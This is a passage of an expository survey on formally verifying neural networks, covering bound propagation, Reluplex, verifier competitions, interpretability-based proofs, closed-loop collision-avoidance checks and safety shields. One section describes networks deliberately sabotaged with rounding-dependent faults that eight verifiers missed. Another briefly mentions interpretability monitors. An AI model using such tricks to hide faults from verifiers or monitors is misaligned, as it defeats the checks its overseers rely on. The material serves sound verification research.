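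Recent work on learned controllers has mostly tried to avoid checking the full input grid. Gross's taxi networks only had to handle the states of a small simulated world. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) studies networks that operate on an unbounded grid, and proves that no algorithm can compute a sufficient maximum input length for testing every pair of such controllers. Even at finite precision, each network is equivalent to a machine with prohibitively many states. The paper therefore extracts a small discrete controller from the trained network, verifies the extracted controller, and looks for conditions under which the result also holds for the network.

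*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) covers methods that compute the whole set of inputs on which a policy acts unsafely. Computing this set exactly is #P-hard (at least as hard as counting all the solutions of an NP problem), and the worst-case computation grows exponentially with the number of inputs and the depth of the network. Some of these methods instead compute an outer boundary guaranteed to contain every unsafe input, but these also scale poorly to large policies.

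## Can a neural network be proved correct without trying every input?

Jia and Rinard could run their networks on every input because a rounding step left only 860,672 of them. Without rounding, the inputs can take any value in a continuous range, so they cannot all be tested. A proof can still cover them all because the most common kind of network follows a simple formula in each of a finite number of regions of the input space.

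### A proof by cases

Suppose the delivery robot's motor accepts power settings from 0 to 1, and a small network limits the requests it receives. A request x can be any number from −1 to 2. The network has two hidden neurons and computes

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1),

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.

A ReLU neuron is *on* when its input is positive and *off* otherwise. Either way, its output is a linear function of its input, so once we fix which neurons are on, the whole network is a single linear formula. With two neurons, there are four possible on/off patterns.

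| First neuron | Second neuron | Requests | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −1 to 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 0 to 1 | x |
| on | on | 1 to 2 | x − (x − 1) = 1 |
| off | on | none | – |

The last pattern never occurs, because x cannot be both below 0 and above 1. In the other three, y is at most 1, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many possible requests.

The same argument works for larger networks. With several inputs, each pattern applies in a region with flat sides, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, quickly finds the largest output there. But there can be too many patterns to check individually. The original collision-avoidance networks have 300 hidden neurons each, which allows 2^300 patterns, or about 2 × 10^90. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the number of patterns in every case, but verifiers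 can often avoid most of it.

### Ruling out many cases at once

*Bound propagation* starts with the range of the inputs and computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain each neuron's value. The simplest version treats every neuron separately. In the power limiter, the first neuron outputs between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2 − 0 = 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the property, because it combines an output of 2 from the first neuron, which requires x = 2, with an output of 0 from the second, which requires x to be at most 1.

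A better version keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input, using straight lines. Between −1 and 2, ReLU(x) never rises above the line 2(x + 1)/3, which joins its two end points. ReLU(x − 1) never falls below the line 2(x − 1)/3. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

y ≤ 2(x + 1)/3 − 2(x − 1)/3 = 4/3.

The x terms cancel, so the calculation no longer combines two extremes that cannot occur together. The bound is still above 1 because the first line lies above the true output for most requests.

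*Branch-and-bound* handles what is left by splitting the problem into two cases. If the first neuron is off, x is at most 0, so the second neuron's input is at most −1 and it is off too. The output is therefore 0. If the first neuron is on, it outputs exactly x. The second neuron outputs at least x − 1, so y is at most x − (x − 1) = 1. Both cases satisfy the property, so the verifier does not need to split the second neuron.

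This saves far more work in a large network. Fixing one neuron as on or off narrows the ranges of those after it, and some of them are then always on or always off. If the bounds prove the property while 200 neurons are still undecided, the verifier can discard up to 2^200 on/off patterns in one step.

Bound propagation alone is sound but incomplete, because a weak bound can leave a property neither proved nor disproved. Adding branch-and-bound makes it complete for ReLU networks, at least in exact arithmetic, since the network is linear once every neuron is fixed as active or inactive. The verifier may still run out of time before it reaches an answer. When a network has only a few inputs, many tools split input ranges instead of neurons.

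### Where the method came from

Early verifiers for neural networks could handle networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced an algorithm that could handle the 300-neuron networks for ACAS Xu. The algorithm searches for a permitted input that violates a given property, and if it can show that none exists, the property holds.

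Reluplex extends the simplex method, which solves linear programming problems by starting with values that violate some of the constraints and repairing them one at a time. It represents each neuron by two variables, one for the value before the ReLU and one for the value after, and temporarily allows mismatches between them. Many of these mismatches disappear during the repairs. The algorithm splits a neuron into an "on" case and an "off" case only after it has needed five repairs.

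The algorithm also tightens bounds as it goes. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting about 10% of the neurons, the bounds settled all the others. When a branch ends in a contradiction, the algorithm works out which split caused it. If it was the fifth of eight, the algorithm can undo the three later splits immediately.

On eight simple test properties with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all eight, none in more than 93 seconds. The best general-purpose solver managed three. Harder properties took much longer:

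- Property 1 limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks and ran out of time on four. The proofs took 4.6 days of computing and about 37,000 splits per network.
- Properties 3 and 4 forbid "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. They held for all 42 networks tested.
- Property 9, which Jia and Rinard later used for their timing test, held for the one network tested, after nearly 28 hours.
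- Property 8 restricts which advice may follow "weak left" when the vertical separation is large. Reluplex found a counterexample after 11 hours.

A network can violate a property without being faulty. Property 2, for example, requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is distant and slow, and 35 networks violated it. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may still give a turn a better score. Katz and colleagues reported that this behaviour was acceptable, so the property was too strict.

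### The 2026 competition

Verifier developers have compared their tools in a yearly competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports the latest results. Each test instance has a network, a property and a time limit, typically between 20 seconds and a few minutes. The tool must either prove the property or supply a counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and no answer scores zero, which discourages guessing.

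According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the organisers ran 13 tools on cloud machines of equal cost, and the main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. A year earlier, there were 16 benchmarks and seven ranked tools.

α,β-CROWN won in both years. It combines straight-line bounds with branch-and-bound on graphics processors, and adjusts the slopes of the lines to get the tightest bound, as we did by choosing 2/3 for the power limiter. In 2026 it settled 3,164 instances, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Almost a third of all instances come from a single benchmark of tiny sentence classifiers, which it settled completely. Without that benchmark, it settled 91%.

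Vibecheck came a close second with 3,108 instances. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. PyRAT came third with 2,679. Ladner and colleagues list no wrong answers for either tool.

The networks vary widely in size and type. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on seven of the benchmarks.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counter­examples | Unsettled |
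|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control systems with safety certificates | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers with mostly binary weights | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
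| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every instance for the largest network, VGG-16, though some of those properties let only one pixel change. It left 77 instances unresolved for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers contain operations that are not piecewise linear, so fixing neurons as on or off does not make them linear. The transformer benchmark also excluded instances that a simple method could prove.

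Tools for verifying collision-avoidance networks have improved since 2017. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances within a limit of 116 seconds each, including property 7, on which Reluplex had run out of time. PyRAT finished each of the first 45 in under three seconds. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that looks for counterexamples and propagates bounds but never splits the problem into smaller cases, settled only 92 of the 186, and splitting accounts for much of the difference.

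Some reported proofs may be wrong. The competition accepts a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, so a false proof loses points only if one is found. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's designers had removed most instances with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose faulty verifiers. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. α,β-CROWN gave one, on a benchmark whose designers had hidden counterexamples to catch such errors. Ladner and colleagues say that a long-term goal for the competition is proofs that a separate program can check.

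### What the proved properties cover

Many of the instances concern *local robustness*, which means that a small change to one particular input does not change the answer. For the vision transformers, the input is a photograph of 32 × 32 pixels, and each of its 3,072 colour values may change by up to 1/255, which is one step on the usual scale. Each value can stay the same or move one step up or down, so a single proof covers about 10^1,465 digital images. A million such proofs, each for a different photograph, would still cover less than one in 10^5,900 of all possible images of that size.

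Most of those images are noise that no camera would produce, so the fraction alone exaggerates the gap. Leaving out ordinary variation, such as a new object, a different angle or rain, is more serious. One benchmark tests a network that recognises objects indoors when the camera moves, and gives an example movement of a hundredth of a millimetre.

Local robustness also means only that a network's answer stays the same when the input changes slightly, and that answer can be wrong. The two vision transformers classify about 60% and 62% of unaltered test images correctly. A verifier can start from images whose correct labels are known, but then the proof covers only inputs close to those images.

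Even these guarantees cover only some images, and networks trained to resist larger changes can be less accurate. On another of the competition's benchmarks, a network trained to resist changes of 2/255 classifies 83.5% of unaltered images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for correct answers on only 66% of images. For changes of 8/255, the figures for a network of the same design fall to 57.2% and 35.5%.

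The proofs have a different gap for the sentence classifiers, which are meant to recognise users who ask whether they are talking to a robot or who ask for medical advice. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network then classifies the list. The verifier checks a box of numbers around several rewordings of a sentence. The proof leaves out the language model, which may convert another rewording into a list outside the box. Some lists inside the box may not correspond to any sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may be inputs that nobody could type.

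Some properties cover a whole state space. The ACAS Xu properties apply to large regions of the state space, and the 12 control-system instances require a proof for every state within fixed limits. The control-system networks include a model of how the system moves, but they have at most six inputs and about 4,000 parameters.

### When the running code differs from the proof

The proof for the power limiter assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. Standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds 2^24 + 1 to 2^24, so 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0, whereas 64-bit arithmetic gives 1. The order matters too, because 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1 in both.

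Rounding causes two problems. The first is that it can introduce errors into the verifier's own calculation. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. It measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected itself when the error was too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. Many later verifiers round lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so that the exact value always lies between them.

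The other problem is that even if the verifier makes no errors, its bound on the network's exact output may not contain the output of the deployed program. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, demonstrated this by sabotaging a network that recognises handwritten digits. They added a neuron that computes a sum like the ones above. The result depends on the precision or the order of addition that the computer uses, and one of the possible results switches on a fault that makes the network misclassify.

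In one version, the fault appears only in 32-bit arithmetic. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly with 64-bit numbers and 0.11% with 32-bit numbers. In another version, the fault depends on the order of addition, which varies with the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed together. On the same graphics processor with the same library, the network scored 0.11% when processing one image at a time and 98.11% when processing ten.

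Szász and colleagues then gave these networks to eight verifiers, including an earlier version of α,β-CROWN. All eight missed the fault that depends on precision. A verifier that calculates in 64-bit arithmetic finds that the neuron always outputs 1, so its analysis excludes the 0 that a 32-bit computer would produce. All eight also missed a fault that occurs only when numbers are added in one of a few orders, although none of the tested computers used such an order.

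Someone sabotaged these networks, so the results do not show that ordinary networks often fail this way. Ordinary rounding errors are usually tiny and matter only when the output is close to the limit. A proof with enough margin would still hold despite these errors, but somebody has to calculate how much margin the deployed program needs. The results matter most when the verifier and the supplier of the network do not trust each other.

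Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier would need strong assumptions about the deployed system. If the hardware always adds in the same known order with the same precision, bounds calculated in that order with the same rounding rules cover the real output. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find the one that gives the most extreme result, which they suspect is NP-hard. Running the deployed program on every rounded input avoids the problem, as long as the program always computes the same way.

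The competition changed its rules in 2026 to address a related problem. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the required limits by a small amount. This effectively changed the question, so one tool could prove a property while another "violated" it, and both could count as correct. Now the organisers run each proposed input through a fixed version of standard software, and the input must meet its limits exactly. If the output misses by at most 0.0001, the tool still earns full points, but the organisers cannot use its answer to penalise a tool that reported a proof.

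The new rule makes the judging repeatable, but the reference software also rounds. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample very close to the limit may be valid on one computer but not on another.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

The verifiers above treat all networks of a given type the same way. If people know what algorithm a particular network has learned, they may be able to use it to write a shorter proof. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out such algorithms from a network's weights.

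Jason Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this with 151 small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Each transformer receives four numbers from 0 to 63 and should return the largest. There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, which is few enough to try them all. On average, the transformers answer 99.92% of them correctly.

The transformers solve the task in two steps. An attention mechanism gives each of the four numbers a weight, which grows about 3.4-fold each time the number increases by 1. Then the network mostly copies the numbers in proportion to their weights. If the input contains 60, 59 and two much smaller numbers, 60 gets about 77% of the weight and 59 gets nearly all the rest, so the network outputs 60.

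Gross and colleagues used this to write proofs that guarantee a minimum accuracy over all inputs. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to calculate the guarantee.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check combinations of two numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
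| The same, without separating out averages | 2 million | 34.9% |

The proof in the second row relies on attention being a weighted average. Gross and colleagues showed that a transformer gets an input right if it gets a set of simpler inputs right. Each simpler input contains only the largest number, the last number and at most one other number. For example, to cover the input 60, 12, 31, 7, the proof checks inputs such as 60, 12, 12, 7 and 60, 31, 31, 7. The transformer largely ignores the order of the numbers, so the proof can assume the worst order without weakening the result much.

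The time this proof takes also grows more slowly. With five numbers instead of four, trying every input would take about 80 times as long, while the shorter proof would take about 1.6 times as long. However, the shorter proof guarantees a lower accuracy, because inputs on which it cannot establish that the transformer is right are counted as mistakes, even if the transformer's answer is correct.

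A proof that checks only pairs must make more pessimistic assumptions. The last number also influences the output directly, without passing through attention. The shorter proof assumes the most harmful value for this influence every time instead of calculating it for each combination. Like the bound of 2 for the power limiter, it may combine extremes that never occur together. Gross and colleagues tightened the bound by splitting some quantities into an average and a deviation, and assuming the worst only for the deviation. This raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with a proof of about the same length.

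### Why the unexplained part matters

The explanation of these transformers is good but incomplete. A 64 × 64 table records how strongly each possible last number directs attention to each other number. One simple pattern, in which larger numbers attract more attention, accounts for nearly all of the table. By a standard measure, this pattern is about 600 times stronger than the next strongest. Replacing the table with the pattern causes only a small error.

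The network computes the table by multiplying several matrices, rather than storing it. An even shorter proof would simplify each matrix before multiplying, but each simplification leaves a small unexplained error. The proof must then allow for these errors combining in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues found that the resulting error limit was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy guarantee worthless.

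If 100 unexplained errors each add or subtract 0.01 at random, their total is typically about 0.1, but a proof that cannot rule out that they all have the same sign must allow for a total of 1. In a deep network, later layers can amplify earlier errors, so the gap between the typical error and the error the proof must allow for may widen with every layer. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why the errors stay small.

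Among the 151 transformers, those whose attention table was closest to the simple pattern, and so best explained by it, tended to get higher guarantees from proofs of the same length. But all 151 have a single attention layer and lack the ReLU-style layers found in ordinary language models.

Unlike local robustness guarantees, these guarantees cover every input, but they are averages. A guarantee of 95.3% still allows the transformer to fail on about 790,000 inputs, and those could be the inputs where failure does the most harm. A proof that a network never does something dangerous would need a bound that holds for each input separately.

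### Explaining smaller networks, and explaining less

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded this work, has since turned to even smaller networks. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple algorithmic tasks. ARC offers them as test cases for explaining a network completely, and says the field is not close to fully understanding them. It argues that researchers probably won't be able to fully explain language models with billions of parameters until they can easily explain networks with a few hundred. *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model*, a reader's reply, describes an attempt to interpret one of the networks.

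In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk about these networks, Hilton (2026) proposes a more modest target than a proof, which is to estimate a network's average error from its weights alone, without running it on any sample inputs. The estimate should be at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computing. Hilton reports that this can be surprisingly hard even when the network's task is just to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

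Such an estimate could treat the 100 unexplained errors as random and predict a total of about 0.1, where a proof has to allow for 1. Gross and colleagues suggest relaxing proofs in this way to avoid the build-up of errors. The estimate lacks the certainty of an exhaustive check, because the errors may not be random. For rare failures, it might still improve on sampling, which reveals little about them until one appears in the sample.

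Other groups have moved away from complete explanation. Neel Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes his team's shift towards practical safety problems in today's models. Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change in December 2026. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the team will concentrate on safety work that can bring benefits within 18 months.

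Part of that work translates a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic has trained its Claude models to produce such translations, and monitors based on tools of this kind already run in its products. According to Lindsey's update, they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A translation can alert people to a problem, but it can replace a step in a proof only if someone can bound how far it departs from what the network computes.

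ARC is still pursuing full explanations. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director calls this an ambitious bet and plans to spend the next six months mainly on methods for finding mechanistic explanations of a network's behaviour and using them to detect and correct misalignment.

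## Does checking each decision make the whole run safe?

Each of the ten ACAS Xu properties that Ladner and colleagues used in the 2026 competition concerns a single piece of advice, so a controller can satisfy such a property in every state and still crash.

Suppose the delivery robot crosses a hall towards a pillar 4 metres ahead. Each step takes it one metre forward, and it can move one lane left or right at the same time. A rule requires it to change lane whenever the pillar is ahead in its lane. Otherwise it returns to its planned route, which runs through the pillar. At 4 metres it moves left. At 3 metres the pillar is no longer in its lane, so the robot moves back. At 2 metres it moves left again, and at 1 metre it moves back and hits the pillar, even though every decision obeyed the rule.

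A stricter rule could also forbid moving into the pillar's lane while the pillar is still ahead. But knowing whether any set of rules is enough requires a closed-loop check.

### Working backwards from a collision

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) checked the 45 original collision-avoidance networks by working backwards from every possible collision to see whether any encounter could lead to it.

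Like Jia and Rinard, Bak and Tran added a rounding step, but theirs rounds the state itself, which is the aircraft's relative position, speeds and heading. They count it as a collision when the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. Only relative positions matter, so they could place the intruder at a fixed point, flying east. They then divided the set of all collisions into boxes.

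| Quantity at the moment of collision | Pieces |
|---|---|
| Own position, in 500-foot squares | 4 |
| Own speed, 100 to 1,200 feet per second | 11 |
| Intruder's speed, 0 to 1,200 feet per second | 12 |
| Own heading, in steps of 1.5 degrees | 240 |
| Latest advice | 5 |
| Same altitude throughout, or converging vertically | 2 |
| All combinations | 1,267,200 |

For each box, the program repeats three steps:

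1. It runs the motion backwards by one second. While the advice stays the same, the aircraft follow linear equations, so the program can compute exactly which states lead into the box.
2. It runs the networks on every rounded state among these predecessors and keeps only those in which the networks would have given the advice in question.
3. It looks at what is left. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart in one of the remaining states, they are outside the system's range. That is a valid start, so the program has found an encounter that ends in a collision. If no states remain, no encounter can reach the box. Otherwise the program goes back another second.

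If the program runs out of states to check for every box without finding a collision, the rounded system is safe. If it finds a collision, Bak and Tran replay the encounter on the original networks without rounding. If the aircraft miss each other in the replay, the program makes the rounding finer and tries again. Bak and Tran proved that this process eventually either shows that some rounded version is safe or finds a collision in the original system. The original system may still be unsafe even if a rounded version is safe.

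### Collisions in the original networks

The program usually found a collision within a minute, and replays with the original networks also ended in collisions. In one encounter, the networks output a turn command as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft they control is too slow to avoid it. A longer range might prevent this collision.

In a more worrying case, a faster intruder approaches the aircraft from behind. The aircraft is already moving out of the intruder's path, but the networks turn it back. Designers often judge such systems by comparing the number of collisions with and without them. A system can reduce that number and still cause some collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

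A third encounter lasts 159 seconds. A few seconds before the collision, the advice changes from "weak left" to "strong right", just as the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values mean the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input scale. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump is the cause. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) suspect that it causes errors in similar networks. They suggest using the angle's sine and cosine as inputs instead, because these do not jump.

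Most of the collisions involved a slow own aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next limited the own aircraft to speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 680 to 820 miles per hour), which is faster than an airliner cruises. With finer rounding, the program checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and proved the rounded system safe in this range. Just below the range, at 964 feet per second, it found a collision in the original networks.

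All these results rest on idealised assumptions:

- The intruder flies straight at a constant speed.
- The own aircraft also keeps a constant speed, and turns at exactly 1.5 or 3 degrees per second.
- It follows all advice immediately.
- The sensors have no errors.
- Only collisions at the one-second checks count.

The assumptions weaken the proof but make the collisions more convincing, because the networks fail even under ideal conditions. The last assumption matters particularly at high speed. Two aircraft closing head-on at 2,200 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between two checks. Bak and Tran say that known methods could extend the analysis to the time between checks.

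The networks imitate an early prototype of ACAS Xu, so the collisions are not evidence about the system that the 2020 standard describes.

### What simulation missed

Bak and Tran also simulated random encounters under the same assumptions, in 100 batches of 1.5 million. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch contained 17.07 collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters. When they converged vertically, the average was 0.07, or about one in 21 million.

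So simulation could show that the networks were unsafe, but it gave a poor idea of the speeds at which collisions could happen. At equal altitudes, the fastest own aircraft in any simulated collision flew at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 882. For converging aircraft, the figures were 343 and 964. Someone relying on the simulations might have concluded that an aircraft flying at 500 feet per second was safe. A simulator that steers towards near misses would probably do better than random sampling, but it could not prove that the cases it did not test are safe.

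### Following the run forwards

Most closed-loop verifiers work forwards from a set of starting states. They compute a set that is certain to contain every state the system could reach one step later, then repeat from that set. Each computed set is usually a little too large, and the excess compounds. If each step made the set 5% too wide, after 50 steps it would be more than 11 times as wide as it should be. It may then include crashes that no real run can reach, in which case the verifier can't determine whether the system is safe.

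An earlier forward analysis of a simpler collision-avoidance system, with both speeds fixed, took 227 processor-hours. At the same speeds, Bak and Tran's method proved the rounded version of their larger networks safe in about a minute on a 128-processor server. However, the forward analysis could allow for sensor errors, imprecise turns and slow pilots, which Bak and Tran assumed were absent.

The forward tools have their own yearly competition. In 2026 it had four tools and the same 12 benchmarks as the year before. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) found in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that the returning tools settled essentially the same cases as in 2025. None of the networks has more than 1,000 neurons, the starting sets are small, and most runs last only seconds. In the vertical collision-avoidance benchmark, the intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below the own aircraft, which is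 descending at one of four rates. The two aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. If the pilot always accelerates in the worst permitted way, the networks meet this requirement at one of the four rates and violate it at the other three.

Training can make a controller easier to check. For a robot that has to drive around an obstacle, one tool needed 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained to tolerate uncertain inputs. None of the tools could settle a spacecraft-docking benchmark, where the speed limit depends on the distance to the other spacecraft.

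A newer method, from *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), treats the whole run as one large network. It chains together copies of the controller and a simplified description of the physics, one pair for each time step, then applies the straight-line bounds and branch-and-bound that verifiers use on single networks. This keeps track of how later states depend on earlier ones, so less error builds up. The method handled 10 of the 12 instances in the paper's version of the 2025 benchmarks. It proved the properties in six of them, and simulation had already shown the properties in the other four to be false. It failed on the spacecraft and on a drone with 12 state variables, though two tools in the 2026 competition verified the drone in continuous time.

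### Single-decision rules that are enough

Checking single decisions makes a run safe if a proof connects those decisions to what happens later. Genin, Papusha and colleagues tried this on a simple two-dimensional game in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* (2021). Two aircraft fly towards each other at the same constant speed. One, the intruder, accelerates up or down to hit the other, which can accelerate slightly harder to avoid it.

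Genin and colleagues call a state *critical* if the aircraft can still be sure of avoiding a collision, but only by taking the right action now. Before the aircraft reaches a critical state, any action is safe. So if it starts in a safe state and its controller acts correctly in every critical state, it never collides, and only the critical states need checking.

Genin and colleagues divided the state space into 23.2 million small cubes, of which only 185,000, or 0.8%, were critical, and this greatly reduced the work. But they could prove their small trained network safe in only 21,400 of the critical cubes. The verifier found a counterexample in over 90% of the remaining critical cubes. When they sampled encounters at random, only 9.9% entered a critical cube, so ordinary testing would seldom have reached the decisions that safety depended on.

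*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) extends the idea to real collision-avoidance advice and to runs of unlimited length. It starts from a *control envelope*, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state, and a proof that any controller following the rule stays safe forever. A verifier then only has to show that the network always picks a permitted action. For the aircraft, the paper takes the envelope from the safe regions that Jeannin and colleagues worked out for ACAS X.

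The test covered eight networks for vertical advice against an intruder in level flight. The previous advice determines which network runs. The two that run after "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed, each in under half an hour. The other six failed, and the method listed every region of the state space where they did, from 5,259 to 49,428 regions per network. In one case, the pilot is following an order to climb when the network switches to ordering a descent, and a near-collision follows six seconds later. Not every departure from an envelope leads to a near-collision, because later advice can sometimes correct a mistake.

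The two successful proofs do not show that the whole system is safe. When the advice changes, another network takes over, and it may be one of the six that failed. The analysis also leaves out "clear of conflict" advice, and even the two networks that passed have counterexamples when the intruder is climbing or descending.

Teuber and colleagues object that methods like Bak and Tran's round the state, and so analyse only a substitute for the real network. The objection no longer applies if the aircraft also rounds the state in flight, as Jia and Rinard proposed. Teuber and colleagues' method needs no rounding, but somebody has to find and prove the envelope first.

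### Checking a filter instead of the policy

An envelope can also be used during operation. A *shield* is a filter that compares each action the policy chooses with a table of safe actions and replaces any that are not in it. Only the table needs an exhaustive check, so the policy can be a network of any size and can still be learning.

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe software that computes such a table from a Markov decision process. For every state s and action a, it calculates

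risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × m(s′).

The sum runs over the states s′ that can follow, and P is the probability of each. The last factor, m(s′), is the probability of reaching an unsafe state from s′ if the system acts as safely as possible from then on. The shield permits actions whose risk is at or below a chosen threshold. If a state has no such action, the shield permits only the least risky ones.

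With a threshold of zero, the guarantee covers the whole run. Every permitted action leads only to states that also have a permitted action, so a run that starts in a safe state never reaches an unsafe one. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that a shield with this threshold also leaves a policy alone if it is already safe.

The guarantee covers only the property in the model. The original delivery robot drove to E and ran out of battery on the way home. A shield for "the battery never runs out away from the charger" would still let it drive to E with one level left, because it can wait there forever without using power. The shield would then block the drive back to keep the battery from running out, so the robot would never come home. To keep it from driving to E, the property would have to be that the robot can always get back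 to the charger.

In Pranger and Könighofer's experiments, an agent learned to cross a small grid with slippery tiles next to lava. With a shield whose risk threshold was set to 1% or 0.1%, the agent slipped into the lava only a few times and soon scored well. Without a shield, it eventually scored reasonably well but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In another grid, the agent had to avoid an opponent, and the shield assumed the opponent would always make the worst possible move for the agent. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid capture reliably.

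For these grids, the software generates the model automatically. For other environments, someone has to write the model and a translation from what the agent observes to the model's states. A mistake in either can make the shield permit a dangerous action. The software also lists states one at a time, which limits it to small state spaces.

Christensen and colleagues use a related filter for networks that imitate a table of collision-avoidance advice. They run the networks at every grid point and store the correct advice wherever a network gets it wrong. In flight, the system looks for a stored correction first and runs the network only if there is none. For the vertical system, the check covers about 36 million points. Together, the check and the corrections guarantee that the system gives the same advice as the table at every grid point, but the safety of a whole flight still depends on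 how safe the table's advice is.

### When small risks add up

With a threshold above zero, a whole run can be unsafe even if every decision passes the check. Suppose a shield permits any action with a risk of up to 5%. A policy that takes 20 independent 5% risks never breaks the rule, but it fails with a probability of 64%. Heck and colleagues note that the usual probabilistic shields, which judge each action separately, do not keep the total risk within a limit.

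They also prove that no shield can both guarantee such a limit and leave every safe policy unchanged. Suppose a fair coin sends a robot into one of two rooms, each with a safe exit and an exit that always leads to a crash, and the permitted crash probability is 50%. A policy that takes the bad exit in only one room is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always crashes. When the robot is in one room, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the other. To guarantee the limit, it must block the bad exit in at least one room, which interferes with a policy that takes the bad exit only in that room and is therefore within the limit.

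Heck and colleagues therefore build shields that track the run so far, including the risk the policy has already taken. Some of these shields guarantee that the overall risk limit holds and permit more actions as they process more recorded runs, though they may need many recordings.

### When nobody has the model

Several groups are trying to learn the model while the agent trains. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a learned model that allows for uncertainty in the probabilities. The paper proves that, under mild assumptions, its shield permits exactly the policies that are safe in this model. The guarantee applies to the real system only if the system's behaviour lies within the range the model allows.

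Learning a model also requires data about actions that may turn out to be dangerous. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the shield as new data arrive and reports a trade-off between safety and exploration. A strict shield prevents the agent from trying actions whose risks still need to be measured.

Other shields do without a complete model but look only one or a few steps ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) covers longer stretches by training a second network to estimate the chance that a whole sequence of actions will end safely. In simulated navigation tasks, this made training considerably safer without reducing performance. But the shield relies on a learned estimate, which would need checking before it could support a guarantee.

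## What do solved games show about learned players?

The rules of a board game describe every position and move exactly, so nobody has to learn or estimate a model of the game. A computer can work out the right answer in each position and compare any player's moves with it.

### Working backwards from the end

Suppose two players take turns removing one or two counters from a heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player who faces an empty heap has already lost. A player who faces one or two counters can take them all and win. With three counters, either move leaves the opponent one or two, so the player to move loses. With four or five, the player can leave three and win. Each result follows from those for smaller heaps, so a program can fill in a table of results by starting from the empty heap and working up.

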